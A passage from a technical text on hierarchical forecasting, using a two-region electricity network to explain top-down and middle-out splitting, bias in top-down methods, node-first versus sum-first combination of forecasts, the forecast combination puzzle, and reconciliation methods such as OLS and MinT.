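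Using separate proportions for each season would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with shares that drift. Suppose the total stays at 100 megawatts while North's share falls by 2 percentage points a year, from 70 percent to 52 percent over ten years. Next year's share will be 50 percent, so a forecast based on the ten-year average of 61 percent will be 11 megawatts too high for North. Averaging over a longer history would make the error larger. Using only the latest year would cut it to 2 megawatts, though in real data a single year's share can be noisy.

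### Local detail and useful smoothing

The same thing happens with any event that affects one place more than another. If a cold spell in North adds 10 megawatts to its load, a 60:40 split assigns 4 of them to South, however well the forecaster predicted the total. A promotion in one store raises the forecasts for all the stores. Sites that opened or closed recently are a particular problem. A substation that has taken 12 percent of a steady load for only the last 3 months of a 36-month history gets a proportion of 1 percent. One that closed last month keeps nearly all of its old share. Fixed proportions also discard any knowledge of which forecaster is better in which region, while weights chosen separately for each node could use it.

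Top-down forecasts often do poorly at the local level. In *Demand Forecasting in Supply Chains*, Babai, Boylan and Rostami-Tabar (2022) report an example from work by Rostami-Tabar and colleagues on drifting demand. When the forecaster chose the smoothing optimally, forecasting each component separately gave more accurate component forecasts than the top-down method, whatever the proportions or the correlation between products.

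But much of the variation in a small series is noise, and ignoring that noise helps the forecast. In the shop with 1,000 products that each sell one unit every ten days, a weekly cycle or a rise before Christmas may be visible only in total sales. Top-down forecasting applies that pattern to every product.

Dividing a forecast of the total by historical shares does little to improve the estimate of each product's average sales. A product that averages 3 units over 30 days could easily sell anywhere from 1 to 5. Its historical share is calculated from those same few sales, so the share is about as uncertain as the product's own average. The method helps by applying the total's pattern over time to each product, and only if the products share that pattern.

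Babai and colleagues describe group seasonal indices, which measure how far each month usually lies above or below the yearly average for a whole group of products. Each product's forecast uses that product's own level and only the seasonality of the group. The two ways to calculate the indices differ in the order of operations. Withycombe's method (1989) adds up the products' sales and estimates the indices from the sum, while Dalhart's (1974) estimates indices for each product and averages them.

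Whether this helps depends on how noisy the product is compared with the group. Chen and Boylan found in 2007 that Withycombe's indices beat a product's own indices when the product's deseasonalized series had a higher coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) than that of the group total. Babai and colleagues say noisy series can "borrow strength" from the group, while quieter ones may "borrow weakness", even when they all have the same seasonal pattern. Product families are not always good groups, because similar products can have different seasonal patterns. Boylan and colleagues got usable groups for a lighting company by clustering the products statistically.

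Li and Lim (2018) used a similar compromise for a Singapore fashion retailer with sparse sales. They forecast the daily total, then divided it using separate forecasts of how often each product sells and how many units sell at a time. Babai and colleagues report that this beat the usual methods for intermittent demand.

Supporters of top-down forecasting also point out that a model of the total usually has a higher $R^2$ (the fraction of the variation that the model explains), and Kahn lists this among the arguments for the method. A higher $R^2$ is a good reason to trust the forecast of the total, but it is not evidence about the split. In the example with opposite seasons, the forecast of the total was perfect even though the forecasts of the parts were wrong.

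### Middle-out forecasting and learned proportions

Middle-out forecasting keeps some local detail by starting below the top of the hierarchy. If the operator starts from North and South, the forecasts keep the two regions' opposite seasons and lose only the differences between substations within a region. This works best if the nodes below each starting point behave alike.

In a study of promotions, Abolghasemi and colleagues chose their starting level for this reason. They had 120 weeks of sales for 61 groups of series, covering cereal and breakfast products that an Australian manufacturer sold through two retailers and 12 distribution centres. The two retailers had different sales patterns, but each distribution centre ran promotions at the same time as its retailer. So they forecast each retailer's sales with a time series model that included price, then divided the forecast among that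 retailer's distribution centres.

They then replaced the historical proportions with learned ones. For each retailer, they trained a machine learning model to predict the distribution centres' shares from the retailer's sales. If a promotion doubles sales at some centres and barely changes them at others, the shares during high-sales weeks will differ from the usual ones, and the model can learn the difference. To forecast the shares, they gave the model the forecast of the retailer's sales. They tried three kinds of model: XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), support vector regression and a neural network.

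They fitted everything on the first 112 weeks and tested it on the last 8. The table gives the median symmetric percentage error (lower is better), which expresses each error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome.

| Method | Distribution centres, 1 week ahead | Distribution centres, average over 8 weeks | Total, average over 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-out, XGBoost proportions | 25.54 | 29.02 | 18.64 |
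| Middle-out, support vector proportions | 25.69 | 29.63 | 18.64 |
| Middle-out, neural network proportions | 27.07 | 31.78 | 18.64 |
| Middle-out, historical proportions | 27.39 | 32.09 | 18.64 |
| Bottom-up | 26.94 | 31.36 | 18.55 |
| Top-down, forecast proportions | 27.07 | 32.32 | 15.80 |
| Top-down, historical proportions | 31.68 | 34.47 | 15.80 |

Learned proportions are most fairly compared with middle-out using historical proportions, since both divide the same retailer forecasts. Over eight weeks, XGBoost reduced the error at the distribution centres from 32.09 to 29.02, about a tenth. It also beat bottom-up, which forecasts those centres directly. The neural network barely reduced the error, so the choice of model mattered. All the groups came from the same manufacturer and were tested over the same eight weeks, so the results may depend on which promotions fell in that period.

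Top-down was the most accurate method for the total, even though the two retailers behaved differently. Choosing XGBoost proportions to improve the distribution centres' forecasts would have raised the error for the total from 15.80 to 18.64.

In the later paper *Machine learning applications in hierarchical time series forecasting*, Abolghasemi, Tarr and Bergmeir (2024) stopped dividing totals and used price and promotion data from across the hierarchy to forecast all the bottom-level series at once. They found the method reliable on 55 sets of consumer goods series and 3,049 products from the M5 forecasting competition, especially during deep discounts. Others still divide the total but account for uncertainty in the split. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026), for example, draws many possible splits from an estimated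 distribution.

### Is top-down forecasting always biased?

Much of the literature says that top-down forecasting is always biased, even when it starts from unbiased base forecasts. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) makes this claim, OTexts repeats it, and *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023) says that it holds for any choice of proportions.

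The argument uses the matrices $S$ and $G$ from the two-region network. Let $\beta$ hold the expected loads of North and South, given everything known so far. Unbiased base forecasts have the expected value $S\beta$, and the top-down method turns this into $SGS\beta$. For the result to be unbiased, $SGS\beta$ has to equal $S\beta$, and Hyndman and colleagues therefore require $SGS = S$. This is the same as requiring $GS$ to be the identity matrix, but for top-down forecasting

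$$
GS = \begin{bmatrix} p_{\text{North}} & p_{\text{North}} \\ p_{\text{South}} & p_{\text{South}} \end{bmatrix},
$$

so $p_{\text{North}}$ would have to be both one and zero. Put less formally, $SGS = S$ means that the method must leave every coherent set of forecasts alone. A 60:40 split leaves forecasts of 60 and 40 alone, but it changes 50 and 50 into 60 and 40.

Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2026 that dividing an unbiased forecast of a total can give unbiased forecasts of its components, contrary to the claim that it never can. In their example, a hidden factor $f_t$ drives two components, each equal to $1 + 0.8f_t$ plus its own independent noise. When the factor is known, the expected total is $2 + 1.6f_t$, and each component's expected value is half of that. The forecaster doesn't observe the factor, but the components' expected values are equal whatever the history suggests about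 it. Halving an unbiased forecast of the total therefore gives unbiased forecasts of both components.

The earlier argument wrongly required the method to work for every conceivable $\beta$, when the method only has to work for those that can occur. Nguyen and colleagues write these possible values as combinations of the columns of a matrix $A$. The requirement is then $SGSA = SA$, which is weaker than $SGS = S$ if $A$ has fewer columns than there are components. For top-down forecasting with fixed proportions, this requires each component's expected share of the total to stay constant, though the actual shares can still vary because of noise.

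That condition is hard to meet, and a common factor isn't enough. If North were $2 + 0.8f_t$ and South stayed at $1 + 0.8f_t$, North's expected share would be 67 percent with the factor at zero and 61 percent with the factor at one, so no fixed split would be unbiased. The regions with opposite seasons also fail the condition. So in practice the old claim is usually right about fixed proportions, though it is not a theorem.

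"Unbiased" here means unbiased given what the forecaster knows, including the season. North's errors in the seasonal example were +14, 0, −14 and 0, which average to zero, so the annual average shows no bias. Using the ratio of historical averages guarantees this zero average as long as the total's forecast is unbiased and the average loads stay the same. Using the average of historical ratios doesn't guarantee it, and in this example gives North 59.3 percent of the total, which makes its forecasts about 0.7 megawatts too low on average.

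Abolghasemi and colleagues extend the claim of bias to forecast proportions, but the matrix argument doesn't carry over directly because these proportions change with the forecasts. If the base forecasts are already coherent, forecast proportions don't change them. If they aren't, the division can introduce bias. Suppose the expected loads are 60 for North and 40 for South, the forecasts for South and the total are exactly 40 and 100, and the forecast for North is equally likely to be 80 or 40. All the base forecasts are unbiased. But North's final forecast is either 80/120 of 100, which is 66.7, or 40/80 of 100, which is 50. The average is 58.3, which is below the expected load of 60.

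A forecaster can avoid this bias and still keep the forecast of the total. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts*, prove that a forecaster can hold chosen forecasts fixed, adjust the others until everything adds up, and keep unbiased forecasts unbiased. The simplest version splits the gap equally among the regional forecasts instead of scaling them. When North's forecast is 80, the regional forecasts add up to 20 megawatts too much, so each falls by 10 and North's becomes 70. When it is 40, each rises by 10 and North's becomes 50, for an average of 60. However, subtracting the same amount from each forecast can push a small one below zero, which scaling never does to positive forecasts. Zhang and colleagues can require the adjusted forecasts to be non-negative, but their guarantee of unbiasedness then no longer holds.

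## Several forecasters: combining at each node or combining the totals

An operator with regional forecasts from both A and B can combine them before or after adding up the regions. Write $f_{ij}$ for forecaster $j$'s forecast of component $i$, with $n$ components and $p$ forecasters. The two orders are

$$
\text{node-first: } \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_{ij}\,f_{ij}\Big),
\qquad
\text{sum-first: } \sum_{j=1}^{p} v_j\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{ij}\Big),
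$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on forecaster $j$ at component $i$, and $v_j$ is the weight on forecaster $j$'s total. The weights at each component add up to one, and so do the weights on the totals. The numerical examples below are constructed, mostly to isolate one cause of difference at a time.

### When the order makes no difference

If every component uses the same weights as the total, so that $w_{ij} = v_j$ for all $i$, the two orders give the same answer:

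$$
\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_j f_{ij} \;=\; \sum_{j}\sum_{i} v_j f_{ij} \;=\; \sum_{j} v_j \sum_{i} f_{ij}.
$$

The first step swaps the order of a finite double sum. The second takes $v_j$ outside the inner sum, which is allowed because $v_j$ doesn't depend on $i$. The proof requires no assumptions about the forecasts' accuracy or the correlation of their errors, so the totals agree every evening, not just on average.

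A plain average is the case $v_j = 1/p$, so combining the forecasts before or after summing gives the same total. Cobb (2017), in *Joint Forecast Combination of Macroeconomic Aggregates and Their Components*, derives the same equality for GDP, where each component enters the total with its own aggregation weight.

When the weights differ, subtracting one formula from the other gives the gap. For two forecasters it is

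$$
\text{node-first} - \text{sum-first} \;=\; \sum_i (w_{iA} - v_A)(f_{iA} - f_{iB}).
$$

A node contributes to the gap only if its weights differ from the total's weights and the forecasters disagree there. Suppose the operator gives A a weight of 0.8 in North and 0.2 in South, and B the rest. For North, A's 60 and B's 68 combine to 61.6. For South, A's 44 and B's 40 combine to 40.8, which makes the total 102.4. A's own total is 104 and B's is 108, so their plain average is 106. Because 102.4 is below both totals, no weighted average of them with weights between zero and one could produce it.

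### Weights for a single node

Weights usually come from past errors. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts in this way and found that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set. If two unbiased forecasts have error variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and their errors have correlation $r$, the weight on A that minimises the error variance of the combination is

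$$
w_A^* = \frac{\sigma_B^2 - r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.
$$

When the errors are uncorrelated, each forecaster's weight is inversely proportional to their error variance, and the combined forecast has an error variance of $1/(1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2)$. For $p$ forecasters with error covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}/(\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

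These weights can be negative or greater than one. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that a weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.6, the better forecast gets a weight of 1.08 and the worse one gets −0.08. The worse forecast still helps because its errors are correlated with the better one's, so subtracting a small multiple of it offsets some of the better forecast's error.

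### Forecasters who are good at different nodes

Suppose A has an error variance of 1 in North and 4 in South, B has 4 in North and 1 in South, and all the errors are uncorrelated. A might be a weather service with most of its stations in the north.

In node-first combination, A gets a weight of 0.8 in North and 0.2 in South. The combined forecast for each region has an error variance of 0.8, so the total has 1.6. In sum-first combination, each forecaster's total has an error variance of $1 + 4 = 5$. The two totals therefore get equal weight, as in a plain average, and the result has an error variance of 2.5. Once the regions have been added up, the operator can no longer give A more weight in North and B more weight in South.

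The advantage depends on how much the forecasters' strengths differ. If the variances were 1 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 4, node-first would give 1.20 and sum-first 1.25, a difference of only 4 percent.

### Errors that cancel or build up across nodes

Node-first combination can also be worse. Suppose A's errors now have a variance of 4 in each region and a correlation of −0.9 between the regions. A could be a top-down forecaster who predicts the total well but divides it badly. B's errors have a variance of 1 in each region, are uncorrelated between the regions, and are independent of A's.

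At each node B looks four times as good, so node-first combination gives A a weight of 0.2 in both regions. But A's regional errors largely cancel. A's total has an error variance of $4 + 4 - 2(0.9)(4) = 0.8$, while B's has 2. The results are

$$
\text{node-first: } 0.2^2(0.8) + 0.8^2(2) \approx 1.31,
\qquad
\text{sum-first: } \frac{0.8 \times 2}{0.8 + 2} \approx 0.57 .
$$

A plain average gives 0.70, so the node-by-node "optimal" weights do worse here than equal weights, even though the operator knows every variance exactly.

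Since node-first used the same weights in both regions, the equality proof applies, and applying weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to the totals would also have given 1.31. The difference comes entirely from which errors the operator used to choose the weights. The error of a forecaster's total reflects how its errors at different nodes offset each other, which can't be seen from the errors at a single node.

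The opposite problem, where errors build up in the total, is probably more common. Suppose there are 100 substations. Forecaster A is unbiased with an error variance of 10 at each one, while forecaster B has a variance of 8 but is 1 megawatt too low on average at each one. The errors are otherwise independent. B has the lower mean squared error at every substation, 9 against 10. For the total, however, A's mean squared error is 1,000 and B's is 10,800, because B's bias adds up to 100 megawatts. If weights are inversely proportional to mean squared error, node-first combining gives B 53 percent of the weight, and the total has a mean squared error of about 3,200. Sum-first combining gives B 8 percent, and the mean squared error is about 915.

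Removing B's bias first is better still. B's corrected forecasts are the best at every substation, and node-first then gets about 444. The bias is easiest to notice in the totals, because 1 megawatt is hard to see among typical errors of 2.8 at one substation, but 100 megawatts stands out against typical errors of 28 in the total.

### Choosing all the weights together

An operator who knows the error covariances can jointly choose the weights for every forecaster at every node to minimise the error variance of the total, subject only to the weights at each node adding up to one. The node-first and sum-first weights both meet this constraint, so the jointly chosen weights are at least as good as either.

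In the two-region networks above, the joint weights happen to match the better of the two orders. They beat both orders when each forecaster is more accurate in a different region and one forecaster's errors also offset each other across regions. In the third row of the table, for example, A's errors have variances of 1 in North and 4 in South and a correlation of −0.9, while B's have variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation.

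| Error variance of the total | Plain average | Node-first | Sum-first | Joint weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different strengths | 2.50 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| Offsetting errors | 0.70 | 1.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Both | 1.60 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.43 |

In the third network, the joint weights on A are 1.00 in North and 0.56 in South. A's errors in South are typically twice as large as in North and usually have the opposite sign, so roughly halving the South errors makes them nearly cancel the North errors.

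Weights that work well for the total can make the regional forecasts worse. In the network with offsetting errors, using the sum-first weights for the regional forecasts raises each region's error variance from 0.80 to 2.12. The operator can avoid this by letting North's forecast also depend on the forecasts for South. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo call this global combination, whereas local combination uses only forecasts of the node itself. They show that the two coincide when errors are uncorrelated across nodes.

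With offsetting errors, global combination amounts to trusting A mainly about the sum of the two regions and B mainly about the difference between them. The weight on A is 0.71 for the sum and 0.12 for the difference. On the evening in the running example, the regional forecasts sum to 104 for A and 108 for B, and North exceeds South by 16 for A and 28 for B. The combined sum is 105.1 and the combined difference 26.6, which gives 65.9 for North and 39.3 for South. This method has an error variance of 0.57 for the total and 0.58 for each region, so it improves on node-first at both levels. (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's full method also takes in direct forecasts of the total and makes everything add up.)

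All those covariances have to be estimated, and their number grows quickly. Two forecasters and two regions need only 10 distinct numbers, but five forecasters and 100 substations make 500 forecasts and need 125,250. Sum-first combination gets some of the benefit with far fewer estimates, because the past errors of the five totals already reflect how each forecaster's errors combine across the network.

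### Medians

Many forecasters combine by taking the median, which protects against a single extreme forecast. A median isn't a fixed weighted average, so the equality proof doesn't cover it. Suppose three forecasters predict two regions as follows.

| | A | B | C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| South | 60 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

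The mean gives 60 either way, since the regional means are both 30. But the median gives 40 if we combine at each node first and 70 if we sum first. With three forecasters, the median puts all the weight on the middle one, which is B in North, C in South and A for the total. If the forecasters ranked the same way in both regions, the same one would be in the middle every time and both methods would give the same total.

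Node-first medians are better at removing isolated mistakes. Suppose five forecasters each mean to predict 20 megawatts for each of five substations, but each mistakenly enters 200 for a different substation. The median at every substation is 20, so node-first gives the intended total of 100. Each forecaster's total is 280, so the median of the totals is also 280.

They can also discard forecasts that should count. Suppose three forecasters each expect a shop with 300 products to sell 300 units in total, but each predicts 3 units apiece for a different hundred products and none for the rest. The median for every product is zero, so node-first gives a total of zero, while sum-first gives 300. The same problem arises when forecasting the median of intermittent demand, except that here the zeros come from disagreement between forecasters.

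Summing each forecaster's components before taking the median can help when one forecaster is slightly too high everywhere. Their forecasts look ordinary at each node, but their total stands out, and the median can exclude the excess.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Everything so far, except the medians, assumes that the operator knows the error variances. In practice the operator estimates them from past errors, so the weights are partly noise. Economists have repeatedly found that elaborate weights do no better on new data than a plain average, a result that Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

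Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), they found that the estimated weight is often further from the true best weight than equal weights are. Claeskens and colleagues give a formula for the cost. If the estimated weight $\hat{w}$ is independent of the two forecasts being combined, the error variance rises by

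$$
\operatorname{Var}(\hat{w}) \times \operatorname{Var}(f_A - f_B).
$$

Equal weights avoid this cost entirely because they never vary.

If errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent from one evening to the next, estimating the best weights for $p$ forecasters from $T$ past evenings multiplies the expected error variance by $(T-1)/(T-p)$. With 30 evenings, the increase is about 4 percent for two forecasters, 16 percent for five and 45 percent for ten.

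Whether it is worth estimating the weights depends on how unequal the best weights are. With uncorrelated error variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight on the better forecast is 0.6. After 30 evenings, the estimate of that weight has a standard error of about 0.09, so it is typically off by nearly as much as an equal weight of 0.5. The best weights would reduce the error variance by only 4 percent compared with equal weights, and it takes about 26 evenings of data for estimated weights to do as well as equal ones. With variances of 1 and 4, the potential reduction is 36 percent, and estimated weights catch up within four evenings.

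Claeskens and colleagues simulated both kinds of case. They predicted an artificial series from its last value and, separately, from the value before that. They estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times.

| Error variance | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring covariance | Estimated weights, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally accurate forecasts | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
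| One forecast much better (variances 5.26 and 2.32) | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

In the second case, the estimated weights cut the error variance by about 15 percent compared with a plain average. But the better forecast alone had a variance of 2.32, so most of the gain came from giving the worse forecast very little weight.

The potential gains from optimal weights often seem small. *Forecast Combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work, cites Elliott's 2011 finding that even the largest possible gain is often too small to outweigh the error in estimating the weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) concludes that two sets of weights must be "surprisingly disparate" before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully.

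The middle column of the table follows the popular advice, supported by Smith and Wallis, to ignore the covariances between forecasters when estimating weights. The weights then depend only on each forecaster's own error variance and always lie between zero and one. A bound in Claeskens and colleagues limits the resulting loss when the variances are known. For two forecasters whose errors have correlation $r$, the error variance is at most $1/(1-r^2)$ times the best possible, so at a correlation of 0.5, ignoring the covariance raises the variance by at most a third.

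This advice concerns covariances between forecasters, not between nodes. An operator can follow it and still account for errors that cancel or build up across nodes by basing the weights on the error variance of each forecaster's total.

### How many weights there are to estimate

Node-first combination needs $n(p-1)$ weights and sum-first needs $p-1$, since the last weight in each set follows from the others. With five forecasters and 100 substations, that is 400 weights for node-first and 4 for sum-first.

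If the forecast errors are independent across substations, the errors in the estimated weights are too, and they average out in the sum just as the forecast errors do. Estimating the weights from 30 past evenings then raises the error variance of the total by 16 percent, whether the forecasts are combined at each node or after summing.

The extra weights are more of a problem for the local forecasts. Each substation's error variance also rises by 16 percent, and common weights would avoid most of that increase if the forecasters' relative skill is similar everywhere. With five forecasters, the error variance more than doubles at a new substation with only eight evenings of history. Separate weights can also be hard to explain, for example when a forecaster gets a weight of 0.9 at one site and −0.2 at its neighbour.

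The plain average is hard to beat, and it gives the same result in either order. The order therefore matters only when the operator has good evidence for unequal weights or prefers a median.

### Sharing information between nodes

There is a middle way between separate weights for each node and one set for all of them. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022), in *Flexible global forecast combinations*, choose weights that minimise

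$$
\sum_{k}\Big(\mathbf{w}_k'\,\Sigma_k\,\mathbf{w}_k + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{w}_k\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\bar{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{w}_k\|^2\Big),
$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k$ holds the weights for task $k$ (here, a node), $\Sigma_k$ is the error covariance of the forecasters at that node, and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average of the weights over all nodes. The first term is the error variance. The second pulls the weights towards equality, more strongly the larger $\lambda$ is. The third pulls each node's weights towards the average. With $\gamma$ at zero each node has its own weights, and as $\gamma$ grows they all become the same. Thompson and colleagues call these extremes local and hard global combination, and anything in between soft global combination. Their "global" therefore means that nodes share information about the weights, whereas Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's means that a node's forecast uses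 other nodes' forecasts.

In the example with different strengths, A's best weights are 0.8 in North and 0.2 in South. With $\lambda$ at zero and $\gamma$ at 5, they move to 0.6 and 0.4, and the error variance of the total rises from 1.6 to 2.0. The variances are known here, so the penalty only does harm. When they are estimated, the penalty can reduce the error on balance by keeping chance differences between nodes out of the weights.

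As $\gamma$ grows, the choice of order matters less, provided the operator uses the same weights for the totals. But common weights chosen this way still differ from weights chosen on the totals, because the formula adds up the error variances at the nodes and leaves out the covariances between them. In the example with offsetting errors, the formula would give A a weight of 0.2 however large $\gamma$ was, and the total's error variance would stay at 1.31.

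Thompson and colleagues simulated 50 forecasters with 50 past observations and varied how well a forecaster's skill at one task predicted their skill at another. Hard global combination did much better than local combination when skill carried over between tasks, but could do worse when it didn't. Soft global combination came close to the better of the two at each extreme and beat both in between.

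They also used the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, with 34 forecasters and six tasks: forecasting growth, inflation and unemployment one and two years ahead. The table gives mean squared errors relative to those of an equal-weight combination, averaged over the six tasks. A value below 1 means a smaller error than with equal weights.

| Test period and treatment of $\lambda$ | Local | Hard global | Soft global |
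|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, fixed | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 2017–2019, chosen from the data | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2020–2021, fixed | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2020–2021, chosen from the data | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Much of the improvement came from pulling weights towards equality. In 2017–2019, choosing $\lambda$ from the data cut the local weights' error relative to the plain average from 1.06 to 0.84, and sharing information between tasks lowered it only slightly more. That period covers just twelve quarters, and results varied widely between tasks. On one task, the soft weights that averaged 0.80 had an error 56 percent above the plain average's. The gains nearly disappeared during the pandemic years, and Thompson and colleagues suggest equal weights until there are more data. Growth, inflation and unemployment don't add up to a total, so the study is evidence about how to choose weights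 but not about whether to combine forecasts before or after summing them.

### Forecasters who cover only some nodes

Suppose a third forecaster, C, predicts 41 megawatts for South and doesn't cover North. Node-first combination can use C's forecast directly. The averages are 64 for North and 41.7 for South, which add up to 105.7. In sum-first combination, C has no total, so the operator either leaves C out and gets 106 or fills in C's missing forecast for North.

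Even plain averages now depend on the order, because A's weight is a half in North and a third in South. Filling the gap with the average of the other forecasters at that node makes both orders give the same result again. C's forecast for North becomes 64 and C's total 105, and the average of 104, 108 and 105 is again 105.7. This always works with plain averages, because adding a value equal to the average leaves the average unchanged.

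Missing forecasts are a serious problem for sum-first combination in large networks. If each forecast has a 1 percent chance of being missing, independently of the others, a forecaster has only a 37 percent chance of having a complete set for 100 substations. Dropping every forecaster with a gap would then discard about 63 percent of them on average, even though most of those dropped are missing only one or two forecasts. Summing only the available forecasts is worse, because it treats each missing substation as having no load.

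Weights are also harder to estimate when forecasters miss some rounds. More than a hundred forecasters take part in the European survey, but not all of them respond every time, and Thompson and colleagues kept only those with at least 40 forecasts for every task. They estimated each covariance from the quarters in which both forecasters had taken part. Covariances estimated this way can contradict one another, implying that some combination has a negative error variance, so they replaced the covariance matrix with the nearest valid one. Forecasters who cover different periods or places also need to be compared on the periods or places they share. Otherwise someone who predicts only quiet months or easy substations will look better than a colleague who predicts everything.

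Simulations by Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, using a hierarchy of seven series, suggest that missing forecasts strengthen the case for equal weights. One design had ten unbiased forecasters and 50 past periods. When everyone forecast everything, weights based on each forecaster's own errors were about as accurate as a plain average, while weights that also used the error covariances produced absolute errors 5 percent larger. When forecasters came and went, the absolute errors were 22 percent larger than the plain average's with the first method and 29 percent larger with the second. Estimated weights did help in a design with 200 past periods and four forecasters who had different biases, reducing the errors by 12 to 14 percent even when forecasts were missing.

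### Whether the parts still add up

Node-first combination of the components is coherent by construction. Sum-first combination produces only a total, and the operator still needs figures for the regions.

The operator can apply the total's weights to every region. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo note that weights common to all variables preserve coherence as long as each forecaster's own set is coherent. But the regional forecasts may then be poor, as in the network with offsetting errors. If the operator instead picks the best weights for each figure separately, the results generally won't add up. In the example with different strengths, equal weights on the totals give 106 megawatts for the network, while the regional weights give 61.6 and 40.8, which sum to 102.4, or 3.6 megawatts less. Medians have the same problem. In the three-forecaster example, the median is 20 for each region and 70 for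 the total.

A hierarchy with more than two levels allows more than two orders of operation. With substations, regions and a national total, the operator can combine the forecasts for each substation, sum each forecaster's substation forecasts by region and combine those sums, or combine only the national totals. Combining by region would let the weights reflect differences in the forecasters' skill between regions and allow for errors that cancel within a region, with far fewer weights than combining at every substation. But it doesn't produce combined forecasts for the substations, and any that the operator makes separately will have to be adjusted to add up to the regional forecasts.

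## Reconciling forecasts made at every level

Bottom-up and top-down forecasting each discard some of the base forecasts. Reconciliation uses the base forecasts for every node and adjusts them so that the parts add up to the totals.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the idea to Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade, who worked in 1942 on estimating the components of national accounts when those components have to balance. Unlike national accountants, who never learn the true values, forecasters eventually see the outcome and can measure how wrong each node's forecasts have usually been.

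### Sharing out the gap

Suppose the operator of the two-region network forecasts 100 megawatts for the total, 40 for North and 50 for South. The regional forecasts add up to 90, which leaves a gap of 10. Each forecast has an error variance of 4, and the errors are uncorrelated.

The operator treats the three forecasts as equally reliable, so each absorbs a third of the gap. The total falls by 3.33 to 96.67, while North rises to 43.33 and South to 53.33. North and South now add up to the total, apart from rounding.

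Averaging gives the same answer. The operator has two forecasts of the total: the direct forecast of 100, with an error variance of 4, and the bottom-up sum of 90, with an error variance of 4 + 4 = 8. Weights inversely proportional to the variances are 2/3 and 1/3, so the combined forecast is

$$
\tfrac{2}{3}(100) + \tfrac{1}{3}(90) = 96.67 .
$$

North also has two forecasts, its own of 40 and an indirect one of 50, which is the total forecast minus South's. Combining them with the same weights gives 43.33. If the variances are right, reconciliation reduces the error variance at all three nodes from 4 to 2.67.

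When the variances differ, the less reliable forecasts should move more. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2021), in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*, give the formulas for uncorrelated errors. If $d = \hat{y}_{\text{Total}} - \hat{y}_{\text{North}} - \hat{y}_{\text{South}}$ is the gap and $\sigma^2$ is each forecast's error variance, then

$$
\tilde{y}_{\text{Total}} = \hat{y}_{\text{Total}} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{Total}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{Total}}+\sigma^2_{\text{North}}+\sigma^2_{\text{South}}}\,d,
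\qquad
\tilde{y}_{\text{North}} = \hat{y}_{\text{North}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{North}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{Total}}+\sigma^2_{\text{North}}+\sigma^2_{\text{South}}}\,d,
$$

and South's formula is like North's. If the direct forecast had an error variance of 1 instead of 4, it would absorb only a ninth of the gap. The total would be 98.9, with 44.4 for North and 54.4 for South.

### The general formula

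Reconciliation uses the earlier formula $\tilde{y} = S\,G\,\hat{y}$, where $G$ turns the base forecasts $\hat{y}$ into component forecasts and the summing matrix $S$ adds them up. Most methods require $GS$ to be the identity matrix, which leaves coherent forecasts unchanged and keeps unbiased ones unbiased. The standard choice is

$$
G = (S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1},
$$

where $W$ is the error covariance matrix of the base forecasts, with one row and one column per node. The prime turns a matrix's rows into columns, and the superscript −1 means the inverse. The common methods differ in what they use for $W$. The table applies them to the forecasts of 100, 40 and 50.

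| Method | What it uses for $W$ | Reconciled total | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | The identity matrix: equal variances, no correlation | 96.67 | 43.33 | 53.33 |
| Structural scaling | Variances proportional to the number of components in each node, no correlation | 95.00 | 42.50 | 52.50 |
| Variance scaling | Each node's estimated variance, no correlation | 96.67 | 43.33 | 53.33 |
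| MinT, if the regional errors have correlation 0.5 | All variances and covariances | 97.50 | 43.75 | 53.75 |

(These methods adjust single-number forecasts. Reconciling quantiles needs more care, and so does a network with several forecasters per node.)

**Ordinary least squares** does not require past forecast errors. It finds the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts, by the sum of squared changes. Hyndman and colleagues show that in a hierarchy with one total and $m$ components, it gives the direct forecast of the total a weight of $m/(m+1)$, which is 2/3 with two regions and 100/101 with 100 substations. In a large network, the total therefore hardly changes, and adjustments to the component forecasts close nearly all of the gap between it and their sum. Structural scaling gives the direct forecast and the bottom-up sum equal weight however many components there are.

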